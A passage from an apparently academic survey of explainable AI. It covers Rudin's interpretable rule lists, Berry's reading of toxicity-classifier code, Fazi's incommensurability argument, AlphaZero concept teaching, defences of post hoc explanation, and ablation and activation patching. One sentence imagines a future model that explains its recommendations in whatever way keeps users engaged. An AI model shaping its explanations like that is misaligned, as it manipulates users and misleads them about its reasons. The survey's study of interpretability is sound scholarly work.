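An explanation can also be true but leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture matters but not what the network does with it. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These terms would suit LIME's weights and Shapley values, since both describe how outputs vary with inputs.

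### Models that people can read directly

Rudin recommends that people stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and train models they can read. This would be easy for the lender, since the networks' decisions already amount to two rules, a limit on missed payments and a limit on debt. If the lender used those rules instead of the networks, the reason it gave an applicant would be the rule the computer had applied to her.

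An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, finds rule lists of this kind in data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the price of length. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Searching every possible list could take longer than the universe will last, so CORELS relies on theorems that rule out most of them. On data from Broward County in Florida, it took less than a minute to find the best list:

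1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A shorter form is also less likely to contain a clerical mistake. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three. A defendant who can see the rules can also notice that the court has her age wrong, although a readable model doesn't prevent such errors.

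### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many researchers share the DARPA planners' belief that making a model readable makes it somewhat less accurate. The planners illustrated this with a chart in their call for proposals, but Rudin points out that the chart has no units and doesn't come from any data. She finds little difference between complex and simple methods on properly prepared tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped far more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

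In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better than interpretable models on FICO's data. She was on a team that ignored the instructions, built an interpretable model and won a prize for it.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models predict almost equally well. She calls these the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This argument is probabilistic, so it doesn't guarantee that the set will contain one for any particular problem.

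According to Rudin, COMPAS is not a machine learning model, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The COMPAS comparison therefore shows that a short public rule can match a long secret one, but not that short rules can match deep networks.

Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages with images, where individual pixels mean little. Her group built a network with an extra layer at the end that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, and adding up the similarities really is the last step of the calculation. But the earlier layers still determine how similar two throats are, and they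 are as hard to interpret as before.

Readable models also take more work. Finding one can be computationally very hard, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what would count as readable. Rudin allows that some high-stakes task may need a black box, though she has not yet come across one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never try to build an interpretable model. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would settle the dispute case by case. Her evidence is good for credit and criminal records but weaker for images, and none of her examples is a system that writes or translates text.

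### Berry and the second black box

Berry would object to an automated explanation even if it always agreed with the model. In *Tracing “Toxicity” Through Code*, Berry (2023) criticises the use of "a secondary representation", meaning an account of one system that another automated system produces. The second system often uses machine learning too, so a person who wanted to understand one black box now has two to understand. In *The Explainability Turn*, his notes for a 2019 talk, Berry wrote that legal demands tempt designers to produce explanations that are persuasive, or just good enough to provide legal cover.

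Berry proposes reading the code in context. In his field, critical code studies, scholars read source code closely, much as others read literature, and they also read the programmers' comments, documentation and blog posts. He picks a concept that a program takes for granted and traces it down through the layers of software to where someone defined it.

Berry's case study is a demonstration notebook that compares two classifiers of "toxic" comments by applying them to more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. Google and Jigsaw, its unit for work on online abuse, built the classifiers. The meaning of "toxic" changes as Berry examines lower levels of the system.

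1. In the notebook, toxicity is a column containing 0 or 1. The documentation for the Wikipedia data explains that a comment gets a 1 if a paid worker rated it below zero on a scale, and a 0 if the worker thought it neutral or healthy.
2. In the code behind the two classifiers, toxicity is a percentage, the share of raters who called a comment toxic.
3. The documentation for Perspective, the company's public service for scoring comments, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is a probability. A comment with 0.9 is not necessarily worse than one with 0.7, only more likely to strike readers as toxic.
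4. The training labels come from between three and ten raters per comment. If six out of ten call it toxic, its label is 0.6.

A high number therefore measures agreement among raters, although it suggests severity. A comment that ten out of ten people find slightly rude gets a label of 1, while a vicious insult that only six of them recognise gets 0.6. Berry adds that a label based on three raters is not directly comparable with one based on ten. Jigsaw chose the word "toxic" partly because raters found it easier to agree on than other terms for problematic comments. Berry complains that a loose everyday word has come to look like a scientific measurement.

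LIME could not have revealed any of this. It would list the words that raised a comment's score without showing what the score means. Berry's method is well suited to finding out what the designers decided to measure.

It is much less useful for finding out why a particular sentence gets its score. The two classifiers are convolutional neural networks, and the notebook loads each from a file of trained weights. Berry names the files but doesn't analyse the weights, so he would miss differences like the one between loan networks A and B. One short program that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU could run both networks, with their weights kept in separate files, and someone who read only the program could not tell them apart.

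The best-known fault in the toxicity classifier was of this kind. In 2017 Jessamyn West, a user, typed in 14 sentences and found that "I am a man" got the lowest score and "I am a gay black woman" the highest. Jigsaw traced the problem to the training data, in which words for frequently attacked groups appeared mostly in abusive comments. No line of code explicitly penalised those words. To reduce the bias, Jigsaw built a second classifier, which is the other model in the notebook. West discovered the fault by entering inputs and comparing outputs, the same basic technique that LIME automates.

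A reader can learn from source code how engineers trained a network, on what labels and towards what goal. In Creel's terms, the code reveals the training algorithm but not the algorithm that training produced. Berry's approach could be extended to the weights, but his kind of close reading needs words, comments and variable names, and a file of weights has almost none.

### Fazi's argument from incommensurability

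In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2020) accepts that much of what a network does lies in its learned features, and asks whether people could understand those features at all. Her opening example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using records of human games.

1. A deep network forms its own features from raw data, without using human concepts.
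2. To communicate an abstraction, the sender and the receiver need some experience in common.
3. Humans and computers have no such experience in common.
4. Human and machine abstractions are therefore *incommensurable*: they have no common standard by which anyone could measure one against the other.

Fazi illustrates the first step with handwritten digits. A person might recognise a zero because it looks like an upright oval. A network picks out complicated patterns in a grid of numbers that stand for light and dark pixels. She holds that no human would or could have arrived at the features it uses.

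The philosopher Thomas Kuhn applied the word "incommensurable", which comes from Greek mathematics, to successive scientific theories whose terms have no equivalents in each other. He also distinguished translating a term, which requires an equivalent in the other language, from interpreting it, which means making it intelligible and is possible even when translation isn't. Fazi thinks that much research on explainable AI, including DARPA's programme, confuses the two and assumes that a machine's abstractions must have human counterparts. She warns that researchers who open the black box may find "nothing to translate", because no human representation of its contents was ever possible. She leaves open whether some other kind of explanation could succeed.

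Even systems that learn without human examples provide evidence against the first step. AlphaZero, a related DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that simple linear formulas applied to its internal values could predict many human chess concepts, such as whether a player is in check or could lose the queen on the next move. The relative piece values estimated from AlphaZero's judgements of positions also moved during training towards those that chess books teach.

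The match was far from complete. McGrath and colleagues left most of the patterns they found in the later layers unexplained. One standard measure of threats became harder to predict from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger. The formulas show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. Still, a network that has never seen a human example can end up with internal values that track human concepts, probably because it has to deal with the same game as human players.

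The second and third steps treat explanation as a conversation between a person and a machine. In practice, one person usually explains a network to another, as an astronomer explains a star without expecting it to share our experiences. Fazi could answer that a network, unlike a star, has abstractions to pass on. Researchers have used chess players to test whether people can acquire an abstraction that a network formed on its own.

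### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves, and the researchers compared its internal values along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. Each candidate concept was a direction, meaning a weighted sum of as few internal values as possible, that was higher along the preferred continuation at every step.

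The researchers then applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the second, they kept only concepts that fitted the internal values from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

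The pupils were four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to find the best move unaided. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. No one ever named or described a concept to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

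| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then brought it back to that square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

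The sample is very small, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves than usual, though they think top players are less prone to this. None of the players practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, which would have helped separate that effect from learning a particular concept.

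If the gains are real, they refute the strongest reading of Fazi's argument, on which humans cannot understand anything a machine learns by itself. They also fit Kuhn's distinction rather well, since the grandmasters seem to have come to understand some of AlphaZero's ideas without a translation, somewhat as a child learns a first language from examples. Schut and colleagues concede that communicating such concepts may require a new language, but say that their puzzles avoid this need. They also admit that their own verbal descriptions of the concepts are incomplete.

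The study doesn't show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero has learned. The researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach to another network, and some of the best players alive still missed about half the final puzzles. Chess also has a shared board, fixed rules and an agreed aim. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins, notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A physicist who could use a network's idea but not explain it to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

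### Why Fazi's argument also counts against reading the computation

Fazi's argument does not support answering these criticisms by studying the network's own calculation instead of a substitute for it. She considers a program that justifies a move in Go by setting out its weighted connections and what each layer passes to the next. She writes that even if a person could carry out the whole calculation, reproducing it would hardly count as meaningful understanding. If the features in a network have no human counterparts, an analyst who isolates one has found a pattern of numbers but still can't say what it stands for.

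Sheh and Monteath, who take an engineering standpoint, want explanations for accident investigations and legal compliance to come from the actual decision process, and they regard most post hoc explanations as rationalisations. But they too think that a printout of all of a network's weights and internal values would be useless for all but the simplest problems. Like Rudin, they look more favourably on decision trees and rule lists.

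Rules of that kind largely avoid Fazi's difficulty because people choose the terms, such as age or the number of prior offences, before training begins. Rudin's image networks don't avoid it, since they still learn their own measure of similarity. Fazi calls for a theory of knowledge specific to computational agents, which would study their abstractions without assuming they resemble ours. She doesn't recommend simpler models or a closer reading of complex ones.

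## The defence that every explanation must leave things out

Fazi doubts that anyone would come to understand a network by working through its whole calculation. Many defenders of explanation methods agree, and use the point to answer the critics. They argue that if a complete account of a run is useless to people, a useful account has to be incomplete, so LIME or a counterfactual cannot be faulted just for omitting most of what the network did. This defence is strongest when an explanation only omits things, and needs further support when the explanation also gets something wrong.

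### A proof that enlightens nobody

A neural network's execution trace is a complete explanation of each output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls it the "straightforward explanation". The trace amounts to a formal proof, so anyone who accepts the arithmetic in network A's trace has to accept that the applicant at (3, 1) scores 3. In the same way, a trace of ten billion steps proves that ResNet gives a certain photograph a certain label, but hardly anyone would learn anything from it.

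A trace also covers only one input. Even with A's short trace, the applicant can't work out what her score would be with two missed payments. She can do so using the sentence "the score is the larger of the two figures", which also holds for every other applicant. The sentence can be this short because it leaves out h1 and h2.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression. A table of a pendulum's position at every second would soon grow very long, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. A table of purely random numbers has no such short form, and there is nothing in it to understand. (Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is smaller than the original document but no easier to follow.) They also hold that people can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. Guaranteeing that a system is safe takes a more precise account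 than steering it roughly.

Both want explanations whose intermediate steps match the values inside the network, and they regard many post hoc explanations as "just-so stories", so they are not defending LIME. Network B would fail their test as an explanation of network A. Their argument from the trace supports leaving out detail, but not replacing one calculation with another.

### Slowing the computation down

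Writing about computer simulations in 2004, the philosopher Paul Humphreys described computations as opaque when they are too fast for people to follow. He thought a computation would, in principle, become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step.

Creel replies that speed is not the real obstacle, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet a programmer can read the log afterwards. Length is a more serious problem, since checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime. Someone who did check them all might still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. Suppose a clerk received each of network A's operations on a separate slip of paper. He could confirm that 3 − 1 is 2 and that 2 + 1 is 3 without noticing that the network picks the larger of two numbers.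 He might work that out from six or seven slips, but he couldn't do so from ten billion.

Lipton proposed a stricter standard, on which a person must be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel finds this too weak if it applies to one prediction only. A huge program might have one path that is easy to trace, such as one that stops immediately with an error message, without being transparent as a whole. Following every path is impossible when there is no limit to the possible inputs. She thinks people need to know how the parts relate to one another, and that even a map of the parts would not tell them this for a deep network, which has so many tiny parts.

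Creel's reply only partly helps the defenders. It shows that a full record alone is not an explanation, but the knowledge she finds missing is about how the network itself is organised, and LIME doesn't supply that either.

### Explanation methods as idealised models

Defenders most want to answer the charge that post hoc explanations are rationalisations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) rejects the charge and quotes critics who call such explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding they give "ersatz". The philosopher Will Fleisher sets out the objection in three premises.

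1. The explaining model computes a different function from the original model.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives different outputs.
3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. The second is close to Rudin's argument that a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Fleisher rejects the third because scientists routinely gain understanding from models with both faults.

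His best-known example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas containing n moles of molecules (R is a constant). It describes molecules that take up almost no room and never attract each other. No such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation corrects for both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, and b measures how much room they occupy. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation both give a pressure of about 0.98 atmospheres. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. A student who learns only the ideal gas law still understands something about why a sealed container bursts in a fire.

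Some idealisations depart much further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not, which is puzzling if natural selection favours the selfish. Biologists explain it with a game in which two players meet repeatedly and each does better in the long run by returning favours. One version of this model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher, following the philosopher Angela Potochnik, thinks these false assumptions help because they remove incidental details of real bat life that would hide the pattern.

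He claims that LIME's distortions serve similar purposes. Near the applicant at (3, 1), LIME's formula is score = x1, with a weight of zero for debt. The formula is simple enough to use. Like the missing attraction between gas molecules, the zero weight signals that a factor makes no difference in these conditions. LIME also considers only small changes, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

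The zero misdescribes network A's steps, since debt supplied one of the applicant's three points, but it correctly indicates that a slight change in her debt would not change her score. For Fleisher, people understand why something happened if they grasp information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. On this account, the applicant has learned something real about the decision, though not everything. Understanding comes in degrees, and an engineer who knew about h1 and h2 would understand the decision better.

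### Explaining as communication

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) uses sociology to defend post hoc explanation. She relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that listeners form their own thoughts in response to what they hear, rather than receiving the speaker's. Language and social convention usually keep these thoughts coordinated well enough for the conversation to continue. When they don't, one partner asks why, and the other rephrases the message, adding something to suit the question.

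Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that the bank doesn't lend to anyone with more than two missed payments. The applicant learns nothing about the officer's neurons and little about his thinking, but can now dispute one of the missed payments. Esposito counts an explanation as successful if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. People often construct their reasons after acting and give different reasons to different listeners. Esposito argues that it is a double standard to accept this from people but require machines to disclose their inner processes. A procedure that explains a network can therefore differ from the process inside the network, and may even use different information.

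Esposito makes a good case that disclosure isn't necessary, but her test works poorly for pretexts. If the officer disliked the applicant's accent and cited her missed payments as an excuse, the applicant would understand him perfectly and could object at length, but he would have misled her about the reason for the decision. People can expose a human pretext by, for example, comparing how the same officer treated similar applicants. The Court of Justice also asked for more than an intelligible account when it held that CK was entitled to the principles "actually applied" to her data.

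*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, describes some explanations that match the model but that nobody can use, and others that suit the reader but have little to do with what the model did. Esposito herself acknowledges that a successful explanation means only that users can make sense of what the machine communicates, and that they may still use its results badly.

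### Useful explanations that are wrong

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes explanations as lossy compression, like a photograph saved at low quality. People can absorb only so much, so a readable explanation can't grow along with the model. A list of ten important factors stands in for a thousand times as many weights when a network has 50 billion of them instead of 50 million.

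Sarkar doesn't think this makes explanations worthless, and the argument extends to explanations that are plainly incorrect. For centuries astronomers explained the planets' motions by epicycles, small circles that each planet followed while it travelled round the Earth. They were wrong to put the Earth at the centre, but they predicted the planets' positions very accurately. A full record of the parts can also be irrelevant. Engineers model flowing water with equations that ignore its molecules, and LIME deliberately ignores the inside of a network. Sarkar concludes that a model's parameters and internal values are "neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation".

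How much this proves depends on what the explanation is used for. Epicycles were good for predicting where Mars would appear in the sky, but they would have been a poor guide for sending a spacecraft there. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS may have had the same weakness. Sarkar also argues that no explanation is neutral, because someone chooses its form for a purpose, and imagines a future model that learns to explain its recommendations in whatever way keeps users engaged.

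### Models as mathematical objects

Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* disputes the critics' assumption that how a system runs is the thing to be explained. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and software is a specification that many machines can carry out. The electrical events in a chip have causes, but those events are part of the machine, not the model. "The score is 3 because 3 is the larger of 3 and 1" explains the applicant's score equally well whether the lender calculated it on a laptop or by hand.

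Buijsman uses counterfactual dependence instead of causes, meaning that the output would have been different if the input, the training data or some internal part of the model had been different. LIME and counterfactual explanations both describe this kind of dependence. Other explanations apply to models in general. Suppose more women than men carry a certain disease. A mathematical theorem shows that, apart from special cases, any test for the disease must have at least one of three flaws: risk estimates that are skewed for one sex, a higher average estimate for healthy people of one sex, or a higher average estimate for carriers of one sex. Developers who keep running into this trade-off can learn why from the theorem, but not from an execution trace.

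Buijsman adds that this holds only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. If the applicant gets the loan because of a flipped bit, the fact that one number is larger than another can't explain why. Explaining that outcome would require what Creel calls run transparency.

Another difficulty is why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse. A computer can work back from a desired score to the inputs that would produce it, but nobody thinks that a score of 3 explains why someone missed three payments. Mathematics alone doesn't rule out explaining inputs by outputs. Buijsman rules it out by appealing to the order of execution, since any machine that runs the model must process the input before it reaches the output. His account therefore depends on the order of the steps, though not on any particular run.

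The view also doesn't settle which of the model's mathematical properties an explanation should describe. Networks A and B compute the same function on all proper inputs, but they use different procedures, and a procedure is as mathematical as a function. A critic could accept everything Buijsman says about chips and still insist that an explanation describe h1 and h2.

### Whether users can check where an explanation fails

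Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know when it is inaccurate. They can check the pressure it predicts against a gauge reading or a better equation, and they can warn students not to rely on it for a tightly compressed gas. If explanation methods are idealised models, their users need similar ways to tell when an explanation is inaccurate.

Researchers with full access to a network are better placed than physicists in some ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these researchers can observe every value exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part of the network at will. For example, a lender could run LIME's formula and the loan network on thousands of invented applicants and count how often their outputs differ.

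The applicant can't do this. Suppose she reads that debt has a weight of zero, so she borrows another 20,000 dollars. She also gets the misfiled payment corrected, which leaves two missed payments. Her figures are now (2, 3), her score is 3, and the lender refuses her again. LIME's formula was accurate only while her missed payments exceeded her debt, and she couldn't have learned of that limit from the two weights she saw. With 30 inputs instead of two, the lender would have trouble finding the limit too.

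She might also get a different explanation if she asked twice. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can differ even for the same data and model. LIME, for example, invents its cases at random. By contrast, two students who apply the gas law to the same flask get the same answer.

Comparing outputs also can't show that two models work differently, as A and B do. Physicists know from independent evidence that gas molecules attract each other, so they know which of the law's assumptions are false. A trained network often has no known correct explanation to compare with. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) discusses this "ground-truth problem" and the trade-off between making an explanation abstract and keeping it faithful.

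Fleisher answers that scientists are generally in the same position. They know about the climate or the evolution of bats only through models, and they judge those models by how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. He thinks people should judge explanation methods the same way. He concedes that current methods often disagree about the same decision, that some are easy to manipulate, and that successful uses may be rare so far, but he claims that nothing in principle prevents the methods from succeeding.

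That leaves open which methods deserve the comparison with physics. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth, but wants to distinguish idealisations from deceptive distortions. She finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are subject to "idealization failure", and suggests remedies. If she is right, a method's developers have to show that its falsehoods are harmless or helpful, because the fact that physics also uses falsehoods is not a sufficient defence.

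### When an incomplete explanation is enough

The defence is strongest when someone wants to know how the output depends on the input. "With two missed payments and the same debt, you would have received the loan" leaves out everything inside the network, but none of those details could make it false as long as the machine works properly. The defence is weaker when someone wants to know how the system will behave in untested conditions. An engineer who knew only that the network returns the larger figure could predict the wrong score if a typing error made a debt negative. A and B then give different scores because of the steps that the explanation omitted.

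An explanation that holds only within limits should come with those limits. The applicant would have avoided her second refusal if the lender had added "as long as your debt stays at or below 20,000 dollars". Someone with access to the network has to find that figure by testing. Preferably, this should be someone other than the lender because the lender, unlike a physicist describing a gas, may have something to gain from a wrong description.

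The comparison with physics also holds only for claims about the model. The ideal gas law describes gases, but LIME's formula describes another model, which may be wrong about the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model wouldn't by itself show how the world works. Researchers test the model against outcomes and the explanation against the model, but neither test shows what produces the outcomes. A faithful explanation of Caruana's pneumonia model would have shown that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. To learn that intensive care was responsible, the researchers needed to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if outside evidence supports it or experiments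 can test it. They apply the same limit to accounts of a network's internal circuits, which give scientists more information than a list of important inputs does, but only about the network.

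## The view that understanding requires analysing the computation itself

An account of a network's circuits gives scientists information only about the network, but for some purposes that is what people need. Someone judging whether a system will be safe in untested conditions wants to know how it gets from input to output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn this by experimenting on a network's internal parts.

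*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to studies such as one from 1986, in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that units in a trained network can encode recognisable properties of the concepts it has learned. In 2014 two researchers made pictures of what the units in an image classifier respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Separate groups worked on images and on language for years before most of them adopted a common name.

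### The argument from safety

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise most research on explainable AI for following a "divide-and-conquer strategy", in which researchers develop separate methods and match each one to a particular audience and task. Kästner and Crook accept that this often works. For example, LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactuals show applicants what they could change to get a different decision. But they argue that such explanations, however many there are, will not add up to an understanding of how the whole system works.

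Supporters of this view think safety requires knowing how a system computes its outputs. People want a system to behave well on inputs that nobody has tried, and there are far too many to test them all. Someone therefore has to predict what the system will do in new situations, which is much easier for a person who knows which parts produce its behaviour and how they work together.

Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label counted for more than the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and predicts others like it. They ask readers to imagine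 a system with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

A tester could also have found the fault by putting labels on fruit, without looking inside CLIP. But the tester would first have had to think of using labels, and anyone who knew about those units would have had a reason to try it.

Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, since nobody designed either of them part by part. They want this work to supplement rather than replace existing methods. It takes more time, skill and money, and they accept that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

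They also reply to several objections. One is that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network has learned, which is close to Fazi's worry. They answer that scientists form new concepts all the time, and they see little reason to think that networks contain anything humans could never grasp. Another objection is that biologists still don't understand the brain after decades of effort. They argue that networks should be easier to understand because researchers have full access to them and can choose to build ones that are easier to study.

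### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Marcin Rabiza describes the procedure in three steps taken from philosophers of science. *Decomposition* divides what a system does into simpler operations. *Localisation* finds the part that carries out each operation. *Recomposition*, which is optional, builds a new model from the parts to check that together they produce the behaviour.

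In network A, returning the larger figure breaks down into finding how far missed payments exceed debt and adding the result to the debt. An investigator would locate the first operation in h1 and the debt in h2. She would then recompose the network by building a new one from this description and comparing it with A. Network B would pass this comparison if she checked only the scores, but not if she also checked the hidden units.

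Rabiza discusses a study of InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues, as do Kästner and Crook. InceptionV1 is an image classifier, and some of its units respond to curves. The researchers generated the images that activated each unit most strongly, sorted the units of the first five layers into families, and followed the connections back from the curve detectors to the pixels. They found that detectors for simple stripes feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors.

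To check whether the units responded to curves in general or only to particular curved objects, the researchers also tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. Then one of them set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the description. Its curve detectors responded very much like the originals. The natural circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe its algorithm.

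This result partly answers Creel, who doubted that a map of a deep network's parts would help when the parts are so small and numerous. Rabiza replies that the parts on the map don't have to be single units, and that circuits and patterns of activity are often more informative. In Creel's terms, Rabiza claims to improve structural transparency. He concedes that the approach may not reveal the whole system's algorithm. He also concedes that it may not provide run transparency, because it describes an abstract model and not the hardware, where a flipped bit could change an applicant's score.

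James Dobson, a literary scholar at Dartmouth College, wants humanities researchers to look inside networks too. *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks* (Dobson, 2023) discusses *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Components called *attention heads* move information from one token's position to another's, and other layers process the information at each position separately.

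Dobson suggests comparing how different layers represent a word in different contexts, and drawing heatmaps of which words each attention head connects. The basic version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. He also expects that "knocking out" layers, heads and even single units will show scholars what each one contributes. These proposals would extend Berry's close reading, which stopped at the file of weights. But Dobson admits that the work involves "more than a little speculation and guesswork".

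### Ablation

*Ablation* means disabling a part to see what changes in the output. Ablating every hidden unit of the two loan networks for the applicant at (3, 1) takes only four experiments.

| Unit set to zero | Score before | Score after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 in network A | 3 | 1 | loan |
| h2 in network A | 3 | 2 | loan |
| g1 in network B | 3 | 3 | refusal |
| g2 in network B | 3 | 0 | loan |

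Unlike LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals, ablation immediately distinguishes the two networks, because A needs both of its units to reach a score of 3 for this applicant and B needs only one.

An ablation result applies only to the inputs the researcher tested. For someone with one missed payment and a debt of 30,000 dollars, g1 is 2 instead of 0, and removing it lowers B's score from 3 to 1. A researcher who tested only the applicant at (3, 1) might conclude that g1 was useless.

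Zero can also be an unnatural value for a unit that is rarely near zero, so researchers often set the unit to its average value over many inputs instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled. They also warn that in some language models, disabling one component causes another to take over part of its function, which makes the first look less important than it was. In one study, the second component compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss.

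### Activation patching

A language model's internal values carry a lot of information at once. While the model processes "The Colosseum is in", they may represent that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting some of them to zero could disturb all of this information. *Activation patching* is more precise because it replaces a value with the corresponding value from a different run. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, uses two prompts and three forward passes.

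1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and record its internal values.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position, overwrite the internal values with those from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the output moves towards "Paris", the overwritten values carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers repeat the third step across layers and positions to find where that information is.

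The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from a prompt about a French landmark finds the parts of the model that deal with landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find where the model represents the language.

Patching can also show that a network uses information that seems to make no difference. Suppose a second applicant has three missed payments and a debt of 20,000 dollars. Both loan networks give her a score of 3, the same as the first applicant, at (3, 1). In A, h2 is 2 for her and 1 for the first applicant, so copying her h2 into the first applicant's run produces a score of 2 + 2 = 4. In B, every hidden unit has the same value for both applicants, so the score stays at 3 after patching.

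Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Copying values from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether a part is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying spoiled values into a working run tests whether the part is necessary. The results can differ. If either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, restoring one repairs it, but spoiling one does not break it. If the behaviour needs both parts, spoiling one breaks it, but restoring one does not repair it.

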